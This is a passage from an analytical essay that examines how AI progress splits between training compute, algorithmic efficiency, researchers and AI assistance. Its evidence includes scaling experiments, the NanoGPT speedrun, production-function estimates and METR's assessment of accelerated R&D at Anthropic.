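| 10¹⁹ | 3.37 | 4.02 | 220× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 2.66 | 3.21 | 3,600× |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (about GPT-4) | 2.28 | 2.70 | 62,000× |

The multiplier is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), so it grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. It can therefore rise from 6 to 62,000 without any new invention. The 62,000 figure is extrapolated too far to be reliable, but it shows how much the answer depends on the size of the run the analyst considers. The paper's compute figure for 2023 is about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-4's.

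Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Compute rises 13 million-fold, and at the original scale, switching to the transformer is equivalent to using 6 times the compute. Multiplying the two factors gives 81 million, but an LSTM would need 47 billion times the original compute to match the final model. The remaining factor of about 580 exists only because the developer made both changes.

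On a log scale, compute alone accounts for 67% of the gain and the switch alone for 7%, while the remaining 26% required both. The developer would therefore have lost 33% of the gain without the switch and 93% without the larger run. These losses add up to 126% because each includes the 26% that required both. Even with better data, there is no single correct way to divide that 26% between compute and algorithms.

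Even the size of the joint part depends on the unit. It is only 3% of the total when measured as a fall in loss instead of as equivalent compute. Equivalent compute is more useful for working out what a limit on training runs would prevent, but neither unit is uniquely correct.

The estimated growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers doesn't grow if it is assumed to be twofold at every scale.

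That assumption may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The essay also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small runs and harms large ones.

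Forethought also discusses an earlier version of Gundlach's results. Along the actual path of training compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. If a government had capped training runs, three years of progress at the slower rate would have raised efficiency about 7-fold instead of 35-fold. Even the slower rate may be too high as a forecast, since most of it comes from one change, the transformer.

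### Direct tests at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested whether the benefit of a change depends on scale by making the same changes to two models, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each took to reach the same loss. They expected changes to the attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier ones, to help mainly at large scale, and other changes to help at any scale.

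| Change | Multiplier, smaller model | Multiplier, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one's efficiency. A developer who tested them only on the smaller model might have discarded them. Josephson, one of the researchers, concludes more broadly in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate.

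The distinction between "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" changes is less clear than it sounds. The combined benefit of the supposedly independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, they would have no benefit at the frontier, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps the full-sized model needs to converge.

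The published multiplier for sparse attention in the larger model, 0.96, is also inconsistent with the reported losses. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the unmodified model's 3.542, so its multiplier should be above 1 under the definition that Sanderson and colleagues give. If 0.96 is an error, it makes the scale dependence of sparse attention look weaker than it was.

Their estimate for the transformer itself, based on published translation results, is a gain of 20 to 50. Gundlach's extrapolated curve gives about 91 at the compute used for the original 2017 transformer. The two estimates use different tasks and compare the transformer with different models, so a difference of this size isn't surprising.

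### How often one measures

If a method's advantage grows with compute, its measured contribution depends on when the analyst measures it. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers when their runs use 10¹⁸ FLOP. On the fitted curves, comparing the two designs immediately gives a 91-fold gain, while waiting until runs use 10²¹ FLOP gives a gain of about 1,300-fold.

The first analyst can keep comparing each new generation with the one before, but those later comparisons are between transformers. The extra factor of 15 therefore appears as a higher return to compute, never as algorithmic progress.

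Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, applies this point to companies' own measurements. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should use the new methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

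Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that automate research could speed up progress without more computing hardware, and the relevant number for that is 2.5. He argues that companies probably measure every few months, when compute has grown little since the previous comparison, so the bias is small. This argument depends on his guess about how often companies measure, and it doesn't apply to public estimates that compare models a decade apart.

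### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that comes close to a long-running controlled experiment. Contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight H100 chips. The hardware and the target never change, so better chips or a larger budget for the run itself can't explain the faster times.

Training in the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In May 2026, djdumpling (2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds in *modded nanoGPT WR*. Training speed therefore improved 33-fold in two years, or 5.8-fold a year. Most of that gain came early, with a 15-fold improvement in the first eight months and a 2.2-fold improvement, or about 1.8-fold a year, in the next sixteen. An estimate that started in January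 2025 would therefore show a much slower rate of progress.

Some of the 33-fold speedup came from faster code and lower-precision arithmetic, which get more work out of the chips each second, rather than from a fall in training compute. Sanderson and colleagues saw the same difference with FlashAttention, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without changing the amount of computation per step.

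The contest also benefits from work done elsewhere in the field. METR (2026) sorted the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. The Muon optimiser originated in the speedrun, but FlashAttention 3 came from outside, and one record required only an upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library. Some of the progress therefore came from research that used other people's compute.

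Contestants could also run as many trial runs as they could afford, and djdumpling's team went through dozens of failed experiments before saving 0.6 seconds. The speedrun therefore shows how far a training run of fixed size can improve while research continues, but not what would happen if experiment compute were also fixed.

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that contributors now spend about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, on each further 1% of speedup, and that the human work has cost about $250,000 in total. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive 1% steps, so the average step cost about $700. METR stresses that the cost per step is very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that improvements have become several times harder to find.

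The records are at least reproducible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reran the human records on its own chips and got almost exactly the same times.

When only the target stays fixed, the result is harder to interpret. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a model slightly better than GPT-2 for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. If chip performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year throughout, hardware accounts for a factor of 16 and everything else for about 37, or 1.7-fold a year.

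### From small models to an industry

At 40% utilisation, a record speedrun uses about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times less than a frontier run. Some small-scale discoveries do carry over to large runs. *Aster* (2026), a paper on an AI research system of that name, notes that Moonshot AI used the Muon optimiser to train Kimi K2. But developers advertise the methods that carried over and rarely publish the ones that failed, so such examples don't show how often small-scale results hold at larger scales.

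A lower loss also isn't the same as greater capability. No experiment like Gundlach's exists for the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Forethought thinks those methods probably depend strongly on scale, because training can't reinforce successes until a model succeeds some of the time, but calls the question deeply uncertain. It would be hard to test because reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long sequence of training stages, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those used in training, for which there is no agreed measure.

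Even a perfect experiment on a frontier model would show only the direct effect of compute, not how investors, rivals and the developer's own research respond. A company could study the response of its own research by randomising the resources its research teams receive. But researchers can observe how investors and rivals respond only by comparing data across companies and years.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

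Experiments are good at estimating the slope of capability on compute, which is the hardest number to estimate by regression because compute and time rise together. The simplest way to combine the two sources is to use the experimental slope to calculate compute's contribution, then subtract that from the trend in aggregate data. On the frontier's recent trends, a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute leaves 7 points a year for everything else, equivalent to multiplying compute by 5 each year. If the slope were off by 20% in either direction, the multiplier could be as low as 2.9 or as high as 11. The experiment therefore has to be quite precise, and it has to measure benchmark scores as well as loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used this approach with the Llama families instead of a purpose-built experiment.

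"Everything else" still includes better data, reinforcement learning, reasoning at run time and ideas from rivals. Once the slope is settled, aggregate data can help separate these factors, for instance by comparing developers before and after they adopt a method. Experimenters need aggregate data too. Gundlach and colleagues needed records of the size of training runs in each year to turn their curves into a rate of progress.

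If a regression on company data gives a slope of 14.7 and an experiment with the same measure of capability gives 10, the experiment estimates the direct effect, and the difference of 4.7 roughly measures the biases and indirect effects that the regression also picks up. The analyst therefore shouldn't average the two estimates.

Because methods and compute interact, one slope may not be enough. A developer can learn more from a grid of four models. The scores here are invented:

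| | Last year's compute | This year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's methods | 120 | 127 |
| This year's methods | 125 | 134 |

The frontier score rose from 120 to 134. The increase in compute alone would have added 7 points, the new methods alone would have added 5, and the other 2 came from combining them. Historical records normally contain only the model with the old compute and methods and the model with the new compute and methods. Researchers using regression therefore have to estimate the scores of the two models that change only one factor, using data from different developers or different years.

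Training a model with last year's methods at this year's scale would cost as much as training the new flagship model, so a developer would probably estimate its score from a scaling curve. Training a model with this year's methods at last year's scale is much cheaper, taking a fifth of the flagship's compute if compute grows fivefold a year. Davidson uses this downscaled model in his calculation and asks AI companies to publish the results of such comparisons.

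## Separating researchers, experiment compute and AI assistance

A grid of models can separate the effect of new methods from that of extra training compute, but it doesn't show how those methods were produced. They come from researchers, experiments and, increasingly, AI systems. Much better AI assistants may help a developer improve its algorithms much faster, or may just leave its researchers with more ideas than they have the compute to test. The outcome depends on how well extra labour, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

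### A production function for research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a standard production function from economics:

F = (γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is effective research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, E^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is 0, effort depends only on the scarcer input, so if compute is scarcer, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

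Research effort then determines how fast algorithms improve:

yearly growth of efficiency = k × F^λ / A^d

This is the earlier growth equation with F in place of experiment compute alone, so λ now measures the returns to research effort as a whole. The parameter d still measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't, with γ set to 0.5.

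| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | none |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The first two rows are fairly close with ten times the labour and might be hard to distinguish in a noisy dataset, but they differ tenfold with 1,000 times the labour, which AI systems might eventually provide.

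### Estimating the elasticity from prices

An analyst can estimate σ without measuring algorithmic progress at all, by looking at how labs respond to prices. Suppose a lab wants to do a certain amount of research as cheaply as possible. It will adjust its mix of staff and chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. With the function above, that implies

ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

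where w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of a unit of computation. The slope of a regression of compute per employee on relative prices, both in logarithms, is therefore σ. If employees become ten times more expensive relative to compute and the lab responds by using 100 times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it doesn't change its mix, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a commercial database, compute prices from chip rental rates, and wages from company accounts where possible and job postings or salary websites otherwise. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their regressions have 27 observations, each covering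 one firm in one year, but the periods they list for the four firms add up to only 25 years.

They ran two versions, both with a fixed effect for each firm:

| | Compute version | Frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, clustered by firm | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error from simulation | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R² | 0.857 | 0.982 |

Even with the larger standard errors, the 95% intervals are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. They fall on opposite sides of 1, so the choice between the two versions affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

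### What changed between the two versions

The compute version assumes that researchers need compute, regardless of the size of their experiments. The other version assumes that they need experiments near the scale of the best current models. It calculates the number of these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, and allows for a constant benefit from extrapolating from smaller runs.

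Switching from the compute version to the frontier-experiments version turns a fall in price into a rise. If the price of computation halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, an experiment at the frontier costs five times as much. Over the period that Whitfill and Wu studied, labs shifted their spending from staff towards compute. In the compute version, they were spending more on something that had become cheaper, as buyers do when it can replace the alternative. In the frontier-experiments version, what they were buying had become more expensive, and the shift suggests that they couldn't do without it.

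The second version's regression differs only in adding the logarithm of training compute as another input. If the compute version were correct, this addition shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. Whitfill and Wu mention this as a point against the compute version. In its favour, they say it has relatively better data.

The frontier-experiments version has a severe data problem. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in the dataset, the number of frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, since the left-hand side is now the logarithm of training compute minus the logarithm of headcount, plus a constant. If a firm's headcount were unrelated to prices and training compute, the regression would give a coefficient of 1 on training compute and 0 on relative prices, which is what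 the theory predicts for perfect complements. An estimate of σ near zero could therefore come from how Whitfill and Wu filled in the missing data. They acknowledge that this version could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed much.

The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. That estimate implies that the rest of R&D compute spending was about nine times as large, though the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would affect σ if it grew over time, but not if it stayed the same every year.

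In the compute version, compute per employee and relative prices both rose over the decade, so the slope is roughly the ratio of their growth rates. For example, it would be 2.58 if relative prices rose 1.5-fold a year and compute per employee rose 2.85-fold a year. But compute per employee also rose because investors paid for larger training runs, which would steepen the slope even if no lab had substituted compute for researchers. Salaries and rental rates also may not be the prices that the labs responded to, because many employees receive much of their pay in shares and some labs get compute through partnerships with cloud companies.

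A negative σ is impossible in this theory. It would mean that when compute became cheaper relative to staff, a lab would do the same research with less compute and more staff. But if the mix with more compute was the cheapest before the change, it is still cheaper than the other mix afterwards. The estimate of −0.10 is within one standard error of zero, so Whitfill and Wu interpret it as a sign that frontier experiments and labour are very strong complements.

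### Why the forecasts are opposite

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, meaning that algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, and the additional copies find further improvements. Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on σ:

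| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than d |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ is greater than d |
| σ below 1 | d is negative |

If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

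With an elasticity of 2.58, an explosion is possible but not certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates λ/d for OpenAI at 0.95, just below the boundary at 1, but its model has experiment compute as the only input. With an elasticity near zero, an explosion is impossible for any plausible values of λ and d. Even then, AI assistance could speed up research for a while if σ is somewhat above zero, as the table of effort shows.

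### Measuring AI assistance

Whitfill and Wu could treat human headcount as the whole of research labour because AI systems contributed little before 2025. Since then, analysts have had to multiply headcount by an uplift factor to account for AI assistance. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of 4 to mean that a company would be equally happy with its AI assistance or with technical staff who, without AI, could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

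Estimates of the uplift at Anthropic vary widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model in autumn 2026 thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concluded that coding agents alone had an uplift of more than 2, based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His calculation assumes that a line of code represents as much work as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

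Staff surveys are hard to interpret. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Even an accurate survey would measure the productivity of individuals rather than the company's overall research progress, since researchers who write code ten times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

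### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The alternative is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then work out why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. METR researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

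METR had far better data than any outside analyst. Its list of this data, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in several areas, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

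The public can check very little of this. Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Its researchers noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

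The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

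Part of the result comes from models that nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same pace. A jump worth 0.9 years of progress, followed by a year at the old pace, produces the same gain as a year at 1.9 times the old pace. But the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts, and the unreleased models are the main evidence for choosing between them.

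METR also gave two reasons why the index could exaggerate the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving unusually fast on those tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than in the baseline period, the acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.6.

### Ruling out training compute

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It had Anthropic's internal figures and could compare growth before and after October 2025. Even so, training compute could have been growing very quickly throughout, as long as its growth did not speed up.

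If so, the additional progress came from everything else, which the effective-compute formula counts as efficiency. Let s be the share of the old pace that came from growth in training compute. Efficiency must then have grown faster than before by a factor of

(1.9 − s) / (1 − s)

If compute's share is one half, the factor is 2.8. Earlier sections included estimates of 35% and 68% for this share, which give factors of 2.4 and 3.8. Doubling the pace of capability progress therefore requires much more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, and how much more depends on the uncertain split between compute and algorithms.

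### How much was due to AI?

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though Infobae notes that METR stressed how uncertain this estimate was. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. METR thought that other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share of the whole year's additional progress would be lower.

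METR's reasoning for the 80% figure is not public. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

An analyst could use METR's data to estimate AI's contribution in two ways. The first is to take the total acceleration, subtract the effects of hiring and additional compute, and attribute the rest to AI. This would also credit AI with anything the analyst had failed to measure, such as a lucky discovery in reinforcement learning. The second is to start from the uplift that staff report and calculate how much faster research should go. But METR considered the informal polls behind the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

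Cotra works backwards from the acceleration to the uplift it would require. She assumes that AI has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, and compute stays on its old path, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or 4-fold to 9-fold. She then raises the figure to about 10-fold, because faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner. This is close to what staff reported, but squaring an uncertain number makes the result much more uncertain, so I wouldn't treat the match as strong confirmation.

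### Tadepalli's reply

Three weeks after METR published its analysis, Tadepalli (2026) objected in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the analysis should also consider experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. Some of the resulting progress would then come from the extra compute.

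He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs rise K-fold, progress speeds up K-fold. AI contributes a factor of K^0.55 and compute a factor of K^0.45, so on a log scale they account for 55% and 45% of the speedup. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

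Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on this equation, and there is good reason to expect compute to rise K-fold in other models too. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the value of additional compute depends only on the ratio of compute to labour. The lab will therefore restore the old ratio as long as the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same.

### Did experiment compute really keep up?

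The weakest assumption is that Anthropic could expand freely. With a fixed research budget and a Cobb–Douglas function, a lab spends the same share on compute however productive its staff are, so AI assistance would not lead it to buy more compute. Anthropic's budget isn't fixed, but long contracts and expensive short-term capacity limit how fast it can expand. The table uses the same exponents to show how the split would change if compute responded less than fully.

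| Response of experiment compute | AI | Experiment compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in full proportion to the uplift | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Rises half as much, on a log scale | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| The next unit costs twice as much after every doubling | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Stays on its old trend | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Spending figures give a rough check. Anthropic's total compute spending grew about 3.1-fold a year between 2024 and late 2025, then about 4.9-fold a year until the third quarter of 2026, when it was about 1.5 times its earlier trend. If experiment compute had risen above its own trend by the same factor, algorithms would have improved 1.2 times as fast (1.5^0.45). That is about 18% of a 2.8-fold speed-up on a log scale, or half of what Tadepalli's full response implies. The true figure would be lower if much of the extra money went on higher prices, and higher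 if Anthropic moved compute from customers to research.

The exponents are also uncertain. In a Cobb–Douglas function, a cost-minimising lab divides its spending between the inputs in proportion to their exponents. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 R&D compute spending and the non-compute expenses implied by Anthropic's IPO filing together imply an exponent on labour of at most 0.56 (5.3 / 9.4). If compute responded fully, AI's share would then be at most 45%, compared with 53% under the two-thirds weight on researchers from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

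Alternatively, METR may already have counted experiment compute among the other causes, in which case multiplying its 80% by 0.55 would subtract the same contribution twice. METR considered experiment compute as a possible bottleneck and saw no sign that it would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. But its public statement ruling out compute as a cause covers only training compute. Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to ask about experiment compute, but the 36% depends on an economic response that he assumed and did not observe.

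If the elasticity of substitution σ between researchers and experiment compute were 0.5 and the two had equal weight, effort could not double without more compute, however large the uplift from AI assistance. In that case, with λ equal to 1, AI assistance alone could not have made algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast. Either experiment compute also grew faster, or researchers can replace compute more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, or much of the acceleration had some other cause.

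### Direct and total effects of AI assistance

Even if Tadepalli's figures are exactly right, METR's 80% could also be right. In his account, Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. The 44% is then the direct effect of AI assistance, and the 80% is its total effect, including the effect of the additional compute.

Which one matters depends on the intervention. The next table uses Tadepalli's shares and assumes that training compute and algorithms each accounted for half of the old pace.

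| Imagined change | Pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Experiment compute stays on its old trend | 1.5 |
| AI assistance disappears, but the extra compute remains | 1.4 |
| AI assistance never arrives, so Anthropic never adds the compute | 1.1 |

Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours regulations that restrict R&D compute. In this example, holding experiment compute to its old trend removes nearly half of the acceleration without limiting AI use. If compute never rose above its trend, the same restriction would have had no effect so far, though it could prevent an increase later.

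Anthropic responded on the day METR's assessment came out. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as necessary to avoid giving others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks.

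### A policy threshold that depends on the cause

The attribution matters for Anthropic's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
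- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

Both conditions leave room for disagreement. METR's central estimate from the index is just below 2, and its interval extends well above and below that. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not have been the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. A faster baseline would lower the multiple.

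The second condition could refer to direct or total effects. If Anthropic bought experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the resulting progress could count as due to AI or as due to compute. Counting it as due to AI makes AI's share of the acceleration 80%, even with Tadepalli's figures. Counting it as due to compute makes AI's share 44%, so compute and other causes together account for more than half. Cotra's summary doesn't make clear which way to count it.

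Outsiders have little chance of resolving this because Anthropic holds the data. METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The data that would help

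Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Anthropic's faster progress doesn't meet this definition, because those inputs were growing at the same time.

In September 2026, they calculated that an acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that the actual effect since coding agents launched was 9%, though they saw signs that it was rising. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% effect compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in research productivity each year, and a 15% effect to a 7.1-fold rise.

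To improve on such estimates, they ask AI companies to publish data on the biggest unknowns, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the labs. Combined with a long enough record of research inputs, these data would help identify λ/d, which determines whether progress can outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To make the figures comparable, companies would also need to state the training compute at which they measured each gain.

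Their list of unknowns also includes how R&D spending is split between inputs. Yearly figures would replace the one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's regressions, and the number of experiments in the frontier-experiments version would no longer be constant. They would also show whether Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster after its researchers began to rely on AI, which Tadepalli had to assume. Anthropic has proposed that developers track how much compute they devote to AI R&D, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

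The remaining request is for direct measures of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. These would help estimate how strongly better models speed up research. Anthropic has made a start by reporting that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work and does at least large chunks of more than 90% of it. But these shares don't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before.

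Even with complete records, estimates would be biased when labs give the most compute to the most promising projects. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts over whether compute will block rapid software progress. A company could test this directly by randomly assigning teams to receive extra experiment compute, extra labour (staff or AI agents), both, or neither. Comparing the teams would show the effect of each input and how much it depends on the other.

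The size of the change would matter. The table shows how much a team's effective research effort would increase with extra compute and the same labour, when γ is 0.45.

| σ | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29× | 1.7× |
| 1 | 1.37× | 2.8× |
| 2.58 | 1.42× | 4.2× |

Doubling a team's compute would hardly distinguish strong complements from strong substitutes, because research output would differ by only about 10% between the two cases and is hard to measure that precisely. A tenfold increase would separate them much better, but few companies would want to give randomly chosen teams that much compute for long. Cutting some teams' compute to a tenth would be cheaper and just as informative about σ. Either way, the company would have to stop teams from sharing compute and discoveries during the trial, or the differences between teams would shrink.
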